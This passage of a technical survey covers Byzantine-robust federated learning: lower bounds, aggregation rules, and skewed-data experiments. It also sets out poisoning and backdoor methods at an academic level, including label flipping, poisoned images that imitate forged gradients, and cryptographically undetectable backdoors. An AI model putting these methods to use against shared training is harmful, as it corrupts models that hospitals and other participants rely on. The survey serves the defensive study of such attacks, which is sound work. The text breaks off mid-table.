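The loss functions in this proof are smooth and bowl-shaped, the easiest kind to minimise, so the error does not come from difficult optimisation. The bound assumes that the server has no outside evidence about which clients are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues note that skew is no longer an obstacle if the server holds the entire training set, as it may when a company spreads its own data over many machines. In federated learning, the server does not hold this data. The bound is also a worst case.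 It guarantees that some federation with this much skew suffers the error, but others may not.

### A lower breakdown point

If skew stays within a fixed limit $\zeta^2$, a federation can in principle withstand any minority of Byzantine clients, though with some error. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the fixed limit is unrealistic. For example, two clients might fit a line through the origin by least squares, where one has only the point $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and the other only the point $x = 0$, $y = 1$. For a line of slope $w$, their gradients are $w$ and 0, so the spread is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $w$ does.

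They use a more flexible condition, *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*, where $H$ is the set of honest clients:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2$$

The number $G$ limits the disagreement at the best model, and $B$ limits how fast disagreement grows away from it. The two clients with one point each satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, because the square of their average gradient, $w/2$, equals the spread.

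Assume that $F_H$ is smooth and strongly convex, with $\mu$ as its minimum curvature, and that $G > 0$. Allouah and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{q}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{q}{n - (2 + B^2)\,q} \cdot G^2$$

The *breakdown point*, the fraction of Byzantine clients at which all guarantees end, is therefore one half only if $B = 0$. It falls to a third for $B^2 = 1$ and to a quarter for $B^2 = 2$. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the middle factor in the error bound is 1/3 when $B^2 = 0$ and 1 when $B^2 = 2$. When $B^2 = 3$, the factor's denominator is zero and the error is unbounded.

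The proof again uses two cases that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose that, of ten clients, three have steep losses with a minimum at 0, three have equally steep losses with a minimum at some distant point $z$, and four have almost flat losses. Either steep group could be the malicious one. The other four clients are honest in both cases but hardly affect the outcome, so the server must in effect choose between two groups of three. A larger $B$ allows the four clients' losses to be flatter, and past the breakdown point, the attacker can put $z$ as far away as it likes. This fits an experiment by Allouah and colleagues on handwritten digits, in which each client held only one digit and every rule they tried failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine.

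The condition also shows when skew is harmless. If $G = 0$, the same model suits all honest clients, and their gradients all vanish there. As honest updates converge, a hostile one stands out more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the exact optimum in this case despite Byzantine clients, provided $B$ is small enough for the Byzantine fraction. They expect $G = 0$ to hold for very large models, because such models can fit every client's data at once. But if two hospitals give the same scan different labels, no model fits both, and $G$ stays above zero.

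### How close the rules come to the limit

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure for aggregation rules. A rule $F$ has *robustness coefficient* $\kappa$ if, for all updates and for every set $S$ of $n - q$ clients,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

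where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. In other words, whichever clients are the honest ones, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of their updates.

The eight zeros and two tens show how small $\kappa$ can be. If the honest clients are the eight that sent 0, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients might be the two that sent 10 and six that sent 0. Their average is then 2.5 and their spread is 18.75. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 6.25, a third of the spread, so no rule can have $\kappa$ below 1/3. In general, $\kappa$ is at least $q/(n-2q)$.

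The coefficient carries over to training. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with such a rule brings the average squared gradient of $F_H$ down to at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}$$

plus a term that vanishes with time, as long as $\kappa B^2 < 1$. A rule that reached the floor would achieve the best possible breakdown point and, up to a constant, the smallest possible error. They knew of none that does.

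Engineers often prefer *Multi-Krum*, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of selecting one. Blanchard and colleagues had suggested it without a full analysis. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They also defined $\kappa^\star$ as the smallest coefficient $\kappa$ that is valid for a given rule. Earlier values of $\kappa$ are upper bounds on $\kappa^\star$, and some that researchers had considered tight are not.

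The table gives the best upper bounds from these papers, with $r = q/(n-2q)$. Multi-Krum here averages $m = n - q$ updates.

| Rule | Upper bound on $\kappa^\star$ | 10 clients, 2 Byzantine | 100 clients, 1 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | $r$ | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | $6r(1+r)$ | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Multi-Krum | $(1+r)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n-2q}{n-q}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2q}{n-q}} + \tfrac{q}{n-q}\right)^2$ | 4.4 | 1.3 |
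| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Krum | $(\sqrt{2}+1)^2(1+r)$ | 7.8 | 5.9 |

Only the trimmed mean's bound shrinks towards zero as the Byzantine fraction does, which Krum's coefficient cannot do. In an example much like the one with −1 and +1, Bareilles and colleagues place just under half the clients at 1 and the rest at 0, and Krum returns 0. For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, this shows that Krum's coefficient is at least 1.

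Multi-Krum has a different weakness. Suppose two honest clients send −1, six honest clients send 0, and two attackers send 0.99. The attackers are slightly closer to the six clients at 0 than the two honest outliers are, so Multi-Krum keeps the attackers and drops the outliers. It returns about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25, so its coefficient is at least 1.3. For ten clients, the true coefficient therefore lies between 1 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum. These ranges overlap, so the theory does not yet prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum at this size. Multi-Krum's upper bound is loose when there are few attackers. With none, Multi-Krum is the mean and its coefficient is 0, but the bound's formula gives 1.

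### Bucketing and mixing

The medians and Krum do badly under skew partly because they pick one typical client. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing* to correct this. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of size $s$, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose there are many clients, half at −1 and half at +1. If the serveruses buckets of size 2, about half the buckets average 0, a quarter −1 and a quarter +1, so the median becomes 0, which is correct.

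Bucketing divides the spread of the honest values by $s$, but one malicious client spoils its bucket, so the Byzantine fraction can grow from $\delta$ to as much as $s\delta$. If two of ten clients are malicious, buckets of two leave up to two bad buckets out of five. Buckets of three leave up to two out of four, and no rule can help when half the buckets are bad. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with a suitable bucket size, the expected squared error falls to the order of $\delta$ times the spread. For Krum this requires that fewer than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, and for the two medians fewer than half.

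This is an average over random shuffles, and an unlucky shuffle can do worse. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, replaces the shuffle with a fixed procedure called *nearest-neighbour mixing*. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - q$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with seven clients, the five updates closest to each of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 are those same five numbers, so each becomes 4. The attackers' 40 and 50 both become 21.4. All four robust rules now return 4, the average of the honest updates.

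If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing beforehand gives a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8q}{n-q}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

When the Byzantine fraction is small, both this and the floor are proportional to it, so the order of magnitude is optimal. But the factor of 8 matters in small federations. For the median with one Byzantine client in a hundred, mixing improves the guarantee from 4.1 to 0.4. With two in ten, the guarantee worsens from 7.1 to 16. Even so, mixing raised the worst-case accuracy of all four rules in the paper's tests with seventeen clients. Mixing also requires the server to compare every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when there are many clients.

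Neither method resolves the case of eight zeros and two tens. With pairs, at least three of the five buckets average 0, so their median is 0. With mixing, the zeros stay at 0, the tens become 2.5, and all four rules still return 0. Averaging before aggregation keeps a rule from relying too heavily on one client when honest clients are spread out, but it adds no information about whether a small, distant group is honest.

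### The cost in computation

Byzantine clients also make training slower. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error into two parts. The *Byzantine error* comes from skew and never disappears. For the worst aggregation rule with coefficient $\kappa$, it is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\zeta$. The clients can make the *optimisation error* $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small by computing enough gradients.

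The number of gradients each client must compute depends on sampling noise. Suppose all clients have the same kind of data and the gradient on one example has variance $\sigma^2$. Batches of $m$ examples reduce the spread of honest updates to about $\sigma^2/m$, so a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ may be off by $\sqrt{\kappa\sigma^2/m}$. If the true gradient is shorter than this, the rule may return zero under the definition, in which case the model stops moving. To bring the gradient down to $\varepsilon$, each client therefore needs batches of at least about $\kappa\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

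For strongly convex losses, the full lower bound on the number of gradients per honest client is of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\delta)\,n\,\varepsilon^2} + \sqrt{\frac{L}{\mu}}\,\log\frac{\mu R}{\varepsilon}$$

where $L$ is the maximum curvature of the loss and $R$ the distance from the starting point to the optimum. The last term is the cost of ordinary optimisation without noise or attackers. The term with $n$ shrinks as more clients join, because averaging more updates cancels more noise. The term with $\kappa$ does not shrink if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. Leaving constants aside, and taking the smallest possible $\kappa$, ten clients with two Byzantine ones have noise terms of 0.33 and 0.13 times $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. Adding any number of clients in the same proportions would save only about a quarter of that total, whereas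 in a fully honest federation the noise cost per client falls in proportion to $n$.

Part of this penalty may arise because the definition is broad and the bound holds for the worst rule with a given $\kappa$. Shi and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result for the best possible rule on identically distributed data, where $\delta^2$ replaces $\kappa$. With $\delta = 0.2$, $\delta^2$ would be 0.04, while $\kappa$ would be 0.33. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the noise terms grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the target error can require sixteen times as many gradients. Shi and colleagues also built training methods that match their bounds up to logarithmic factors, although for strongly convex losses a gap of some powers of $L/\mu$ remains. Faster optimisation alone can therefore bring little further improvement, and the Byzantine error remains however long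 the clients train.

### Errors that the theorems do not measure

All these results concern $F_H$, the average loss of the honest clients, or the length of its gradient. For neural networks, they usually guarantee only that training reaches a point where this gradient is small, and the model at that point may be inaccurate. The proofs also assume that each client sends a gradient, or a running average of gradients, in every round. FedAvg clients take many steps before sending an update, so the bounds do not apply to their updates without further analysis.

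A model with low average loss or high test accuracy can still contain a backdoor. If no honest hospital has a scan with the mark in the corner, a classifier that labels every marked scan "clear" can still minimise $F_H$ and satisfy every bound in these papers with no error. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore limit their claims to overall accuracy and describe targeted backdoors, which are easier to exploit when data are skewed, as an open problem.

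Attackers can also exploit the error that a robust rule allows in every round. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ may be off by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times the square root of the honest spread, and attackers can push in the same direction each time. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks on identically distributed data in which a small, consistent bias goes unnoticed in any single round but adds up until training fails. Skewed data increases the honest spread, so attackers can hide a larger bias in it. Planting a backdoor takes far less accumulated change than making training fail, because it only has to alter the model's answer on marked scans.

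## Theory of poisoned data and backdoors when every computation is proved correct

Suppose each of the ten hospitals commits to its dataset before the first round and then proves, as in Helen, that it computed every update correctly from that dataset. An attacker can then choose only the records in its own dataset. Theorists have reached different conclusions about how much harm this allows, largely because some assume the attacker chooses its records once and others assume it can choose again in every round.

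### Reproducing a forged update with false records

For some kinds of model, false records can do everything that a forged update can. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for *personalised* federated learning, in which every client $k$ keeps a model $\theta_k$ of its own and the server keeps a common model $\rho$. Training minimises

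$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} L_k(\theta_k, D_k) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert \rho - \theta_k \rVert^2$$

The first sum fits each client's model to its data $D_k$, and the second pulls all the models together. In each round a client refits its own model and reports only $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_k)$, the gradient of its term in the second sum.

The attacker wants to move the common model $\rho$ to a target. Assume that the losses are convex, that the learning rate is constant, and that a client with enough data labelled by a model will learn that model. Then a converging sequence of forged gradients can bring $\rho$ to the target if and only if some dataset can bring $\rho$ as close to the target as the attacker likes.

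The proof converts the attacker's gradient into a model, then the model into data. If the gradient converges to $g$, then $g$ is what an honest client would report if its own model were fixed at $\rho - g/(2\lambda)$. The attacker can therefore label many inputs with that model's outputs, and honest training on those records will produce the model.

In the earlier example, two clients sent 2 and 3, and a third forced the average to 100 by sending 295. Now suppose each model is the slope of a line, and the two honest hospitals have so much data that their own slopes stay at 2 and 3. The best common slope is the average of the three. The attacker again needs 295, which it can get by training honestly on records in which $y = 295x$, and every proof of that training is valid. It only needs enough of these records to outweigh the pull towards the common model.

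Range checks on the records make this harder. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that for linear regression a single false record is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of clients $n$ and its label in proportion to $n^2$. A basic outlier check could therefore catch it. The attacker can instead use about $n^2$ records with inputs of ordinary size, so a federation would have to limit both the number of records each client may use and the size of their values.

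Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried the attack on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted a model that reads every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones. The forged-gradient version failed when the penalty was the plain distance $\lVert \rho - \theta_k \rVert$ instead of its square. With the plain distance, no client's gradient can be longer than $\lambda$, and the common model behaves much like a geometric median.

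The equivalence holds only under narrow conditions. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression have the learning property it requires, but deep neural networks generally don't. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so data labelled by a network don't determine a unique set of parameters. The theory extends to a deep network only if every layer except the last is already trained and fixed, and the attacker can produce inputs with whatever internal representation the attack needs.

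Within those conditions, limits on robustness to Byzantine clients also apply to false data. The error is the distance from the common model to the average of the honest clients' preferred models. If $q$ of $n$ clients poison their data, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error below $q/(n-q)$ times the largest distance between two honest clients' preferred models. With two poisoners among ten hospitals, the factor is a quarter. Proofs of training cannot lower this bound, because the poisoners train correctly on false data.

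### Neural networks and poison that changes every round

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested whether poisoned images could imitate harmful gradients in networks that the equivalence does not cover. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. Their attacker knew the model's current parameters, had a sample of similar data, and added new images at every training step. All pixel values stayed within the normal range.

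With ordinary gradient descent and averaging, three of four training runs collapsed when poisoned images made up 1% of the data in each step. At 5%, they also drastically reduced accuracy under a version of Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10%.

The outcome changed when the server used Adam, an optimiser that rescales every step. Forged gradients at 1% still kept the model at about 10% accuracy throughout training. Poisoned images at 1% left its best accuracy above 66%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. Even at 20%, they lowered it only to between 61% and 63%, although the model then needed 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best result instead of 4. Tighter limits on the permitted images weakened the attack further. Poisoned data can therefore do as much damage as forged gradients in some set-ups, but less reliably.

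El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied a still more restricted attacker, which could not alter the images and could change only a limited share of the labels, though it could choose different ones in each round. Changing 5% of all labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable under averaging, and well-chosen changes did much more harm than random ones. The attack also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. For the same total number of changes, an attacker that could access many records and changed a small share of them could do more damage than one that could access few records and changed a large share.

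Both attacks depend on adjusting the data to the current model. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, and the attacker in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's paper can also see the gradients. A hospital that committed to its scans before the first round could not carry out either attack in this form. Commitment protects less when clients gather new data during training, as phones do with typed text. A phone can commit only to the text it has so far, and by the next round it has received a new model and may hold new text.

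### What a fixed dataset takes away

Bareilles and colleagues write that the papers by Farhadkhani's and Bouaziz's groups suggest equivalences between gradient attacks and data poisoning. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the two differ when attackers must fix their data before training. They study training with a robust aggregation rule and point out that the 2022 theorem covers only training without one.

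Their measure is *stability*. Take the honest clients' records $S$, replace one record to get $S'$, train once on each, and compare the two models on any test example $z$. A training algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all such pairs,

$$\sup_{z}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The same $\varepsilon$ limits the expected *generalisation error*, the difference between a model's loss on its training records and its loss on new records from the same sources. If no single record affects the model much, its good training results cannot come from memorising individual records.

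The server in these proofs uses a rule called SMEA. It looks for the $n - q$ updates that vary least among themselves and averages them. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, no gradient is longer than $C$, each client holds $m$ records, and training takes $T$ steps with a small learning rate $\eta$. Boudou and colleagues proved that under data poisoning

$$\varepsilon \le 2\eta C^2 T\left(\frac{q}{n-q} + \frac{1}{(n-q)\,m}\right)$$

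and that this is the best possible bound up to a constant. The second term reflects the replaced record itself, and the first reflects the poisoners. With 100 clients, ten of them poisoners, and 1,000 records each, the second term is about 0.00001 and the first is 0.11.

Robust selection can cause this much instability because a tiny change may alter which clients the server selects. Suppose three clients report 0, −10 and 9.9, and the server averages the two closest values. It picks 0 and 9.9, which average 4.95. If a change to one of the first client's 100 records moves that client's update from 0 to −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −10. The average is then −5.05, so the model moves in the opposite direction.

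Byzantine clients can do more damage. When they make up at least a third of the clients, they can make the first term at least of the order of $\sqrt{q/(n-2q)}$. For smaller fractions, Boudou and colleagues give an upper bound of about this order but do not prove that attackers can reach it. The table leaves out constants.

| Misbehaving clients out of 100 | Data poisoning, $q/(n-q)$ | Byzantine, $\sqrt{q/(n-2q)}$ | What is proved for Byzantine clients |
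|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | An upper bound of this order |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 | Attackers can do at least this much |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 | Attackers can do at least this much |

The Byzantine clients in the proof do two things that a poisoner cannot. They send updates at least twice as large as any permitted record could produce, chosen so that the server discards at least half of the honest clients. They also watch the honest clients' messages and change their behaviour when a single honest record changes. Requiring every client to prove that its update follows from committed, range-checked data would expose both behaviours.

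The theorem thus puts a value on proofs of training. In the worst case, the generalisation error under Byzantine attack exceeds that under any data poisoning by a factor of the order of

$$\frac{n-q}{\sqrt{q\,(n-2q)}}$$

This is 2 when a third of the clients misbehave and about 5 when 49 of 100 do. Federations with fewer attackers are probably more common, and the size of the advantage in them is not yet known. Boudou and colleagues simulated 15 clients with one record each and found that Byzantine attacks caused larger errors for every number of attackers from one to seven.

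The advantage does not extend to the training loss. Earlier work found the same guarantees on that loss for both kinds of attacker, because false data can distort the direction of a training step as badly as a forged update can. Skewed data therefore still imposes a minimum error on robust aggregation. Boudou and colleagues recommend combining zero-knowledge proofs, which stop Byzantine behaviour, with learning methods that tolerate bad data.

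Even true records can do some harm. In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed proved that in any learning protocol with $n$ parties, an attacker who controls $q$ of them can raise the average error on a test example of its choice. If that error is $\mu$ without an attack and varies between training runs with variance $\nu$, the attacker can raise it to about

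$$\mu + \frac{q}{n}\cdot\frac{\nu}{2}$$

Suppose one training run in five misclassifies a certain scan. Then $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so one corrupt hospital in ten can raise the chance of misclassifying it to at least about 20.8%. This guaranteed increase is small. The attacker needs no wrong labels if the honest data have none, because it can pick genuine examples that happen to favour the outcome it wants. A radiologist who checked each example would find nothing false. The proof assumes that the attacker sees all earlier examples before picking the next, so it does not directly cover hospitals that all commit to hidden data in advance.

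### When the plain mean does better

The case against the plain mean is weaker if clients can only submit updates that real training produces. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies poisoners who change labels but leave the inputs alone and otherwise follow the protocol. It shows that the mean can beat robust rules when honest clients' data differ greatly.

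The ten updates from the previous section, eight of 0 and two of 10, are an example. Suppose one of the clients that sent 0 is a poisoner. The honest average is then about 2.2. The mean of all ten updates is 2, an error of about 0.2, while the four robust rules, set to withstand two bad clients, return 0, an error of about 2.2. If the poisoner is instead one of the clients that sent 10, the honest average is about 1.1, and the error is about 0.9 for the mean and 1.1 for the robust rules. The mean is closer in both cases because it gives the poisoner's update a weight of only one tenth, while the robust rules discard the updates of honest clients with unusual data.

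This does not contradict the proof that one client can force an average to any value. That proof needs an update of unlimited size. If a client that should have sent 0 sends 295 instead, the mean rises to 31.5. Changing labels cannot produce such an update. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, the gradient on an example with input $x$ and label $y$ has one block for each class $j$,

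$$(p_j - \mathbf{1}[y = j])\,x$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$, and the bracket is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Changing a label from "pneumonia" to "clear" adds $x$ to one block and subtracts it from another. The gradient on that example therefore moves by exactly $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert$, whatever the model's parameters are.

Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, $\xi$ the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and that average, and $\delta$ the fraction of poisoned clients. Peng and colleagues proved that training with the mean reduces the average squared gradient to the order of $\delta^2 A^2$. No method that treats clients alike can guarantee a lower order than $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$. The mean is therefore optimal up to a constant when $A$ is no larger than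 about $\xi$. In softmax regression, this condition holds when each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has and all clients' inputs are of similar size.

The next table gives the guaranteed errors for that case in units of $\xi^2$, without constants. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, and centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point.

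| Rule | Order of the error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The figures for the robust rules are upper bounds, so they alone do not prove that these rules do worse. Peng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They trained models on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held one class, the mean was the most accurate rule in every test, though the attack still reduced its accuracy. When the data were evenly mixed, the mean was clearly the least accurate rule in softmax regression and about level with most others in neural networks.

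These tests used simple label changes, such as relabelling every digit $b$ as $9 - b$. The attack by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi shows that an attacker who chooses labels more carefully in every round can seriously damage the mean, even though each update is bounded. The result also assumes honest inputs. A client that can invent records could use one with enormous values, like the single false record in linear regression. In softmax regression, range checks on the inputs and proofs of training would together keep $A$ bounded. With both in place, a federation of very different hospitals could reasonably prefer the mean.

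### Searching the finished model for a backdoor

Neither low average loss nor good generalisation rules out a backdoor, so the server could examine the finished model for one. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the server does not need to see any client's data, but there are mathematical limits to what such a search can find.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues describe two of these limits in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). One is that deciding whether a network has a backdoor is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables. A small network can output 1 when its inputs satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. It differs from a network that always outputs 0 only if some inputs satisfy the formula. Anyone who could always tell whether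 a suspect network ever differs from a clean one could therefore tell whether any such formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

Their other argument is that a backdoor can evade searches that follow the model's gradient towards suspicious inputs. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of 50 pixels, each black or white. There are $2^{50}$ such patterns, about a thousand trillion. A single artificial neuron can count the pixels that match the trigger, subtract 49 and output zero if the result is negative, so it responds only to the trigger. If the pixels can also be grey, the neuron responds in only $1/50!$ of the input space, roughly one part in $10^{64}$. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so it gives the search no direction towards the trigger.

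NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are hard to find. A defender who guesses the kind of trigger may find one quickly. These arguments also concern a finished network, whoever built it, and do not show that one client among ten could produce such a network through its share of the average.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives stronger results that rest on cryptography. One construction adds a digital signature check to an ordinary classifier. The classifier gives its normal answer unless the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature.

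This construction alters the model, so proofs of training would expose it. Such proofs would not expose their other construction, which applies to models that first pass their input through randomly drawn features and then learn how to weight them. The attacker draws the features from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction, and then runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these features from properly drawn ones, even with access to the full model and the training data. Anyone who knows the secret direction can change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

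In both constructions, the attacker is a company that trains the whole model for a customer, controlling the program in one case and the random numbers in the other. A hospital in a federation controls neither, since the server supplies the training program and the starting parameters. The theorems therefore neither show nor rule out that a client who can choose only its own records could plant an undetectable backdoor. In a federation, they apply most directly to the server. The hospitals could guard against a malicious server by drawing the model's random numbers jointly, using a coin-tossing protocol whose result no single party controls, and requiring the training proof to cover those numbers too.

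## Experiments on skewed and faulty data without an attacker

Federated training can also go wrong when every client is honest and every proof is valid. The children's hospital follows the prescribed training on accurate records, and the hospital with the faulty export script believes it is doing the same. Since 2018, researchers have measured how much such clients reduce accuracy, mostly by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients so that each gets an unrepresentative share.

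### Kinds of skew and how experiments create them

*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for skew in the mix of labels (*label skew*), in the inputs (*feature skew*) and in the amount of data (*quantity skew*). The benchmark imitates differences in data quality, such as those between good and poor cameras, by adding more random noise to some clients' inputs than to others'.

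The benchmark leaves out cases where clients label the same input differently, because most studies assume that all clients share one correct relation between inputs and labels. It therefore covers the children's hospital but not two hospitals with different thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia.

The simplest way to create label skew is to give each client only one or two classes. A more flexible method draws each client's mix of labels from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces random lists of shares that add up to one. With ten classes and the same parameter $\alpha$ for each class, two random examples from one client have the same label with probability

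$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{10\alpha + 1}$$

If all clients had an even mix, this would be 10%. The table describes clients with 500 images each.

| $\alpha$ per class | Chance of the same label | Typical client |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | About 50 images of each class |
| 1 | 18% | Most classes, in very uneven numbers |
| 0.5 | 25% | A few classes supply most of the images |
| 0.1 | 55% | One or two classes dominate |
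| 0.01 | 92% | Almost always a single class |

The same parameter value can mean different things in different papers. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided their parameter equally among the ten classes, so their value of 1 corresponds to 0.1 in the table. Li, Diao and colleagues instead used the distribution to split each class among the clients, which also gives some clients more data than others.

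### Client drift

Label skew does much of its damage through *client drift*. In FedAvg a client takes many training steps before it reports, and each step takes it closer to the model that suits its own data. Suppose two clients of equal weight have the losses

$$F_1(w) = \frac{w^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_2(w) = \frac{9(w-10)^2}{2}$$

The first client's best model is 0 and the second's is 10. If both train until they reach their own minimum, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5. Both start the next round from 5 and end at 0 and 10 again, so the average stays at 5. But the joint loss is lowest at $w = 9$, where $w + 9(w-10) = 0$. The average loss there is 22.5, compared with 62.5 at 5. FedAvg misses the joint minimum because it weights the two clients' minima equally, even though the second client's loss rises nine times as steeply.

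If each client takes only one step per round, this error disappears, because the server then averages gradients taken at the same point. With a learning rate of 0.1, training settles at these values:

| Local steps per round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

A smaller learning rate also helps. At 0.01, ten steps per round lead to 8.6 instead of 6.1, but training takes longer. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) proved that FedAvg cannot avoid this slowdown. For some strongly convex losses, FedAvg's error after $R$ rounds is at least of the order of $G^2/(\mu R^2)$, where $G$ again measures how far clients disagree at the best model and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature. The bound holds even if every client joins every round and computes gradients on all its data.

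Drift causes only part of the harm from skewed data. A better training method can bring the federation to $w = 9$, but no single model suits both clients. At $w = 9$ the first client's loss is 40.5, while a model of its own could reduce it to 0.

### Accuracy lost to label skew

Zhao, Li and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018). They divided three datasets among ten clients, either evenly or so that each client held only one or two classes. With an even split, FedAvg performed about as well as ordinary training on the pooled data. With one class per client, it lost up to 11 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits, 51 on CIFAR-10 and 55 on recordings of spoken keywords. With two classes per client, the largest losses were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

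They also varied the skew gradually. Their measure adds up, over all classes, the absolute difference between a class's share of a client's data and its share of the whole population. It is 0 when the two mixes match and 1.8 when a client holds only one of ten equally common classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell slowly at first, from 81.0% at 0 to 80.2% at 0.72 and 73.8% at 1.44, then dropped to 44.0% at 1.8.

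Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, found the same pattern with 30 clients. They measured skew by the Hellinger distance between two clients' label mixes $P$ and $Q$,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{y}\left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for clients with no class in common. If one hospital has only pneumonia scans and another has half pneumonia and half clear, the distance is 0.54. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg scored 66.1% at a distance of 0, 63.4% at 0.5, 58.9% at 0.75 and 43.2% at 0.9. Training on the pooled data gave 70.5%, so federated training cost about 4 points even without skew. The steepest fall was on Covtype, a table of land measurements for predicting forest type, where FedAvg went from 95.0% to 59.1%.

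The next table compares FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in three studies.

| Study | Even split | Moderate skew | Severe skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 81.0% | 73.8% (measure of 1.44) | 44.0% (one class per client) |
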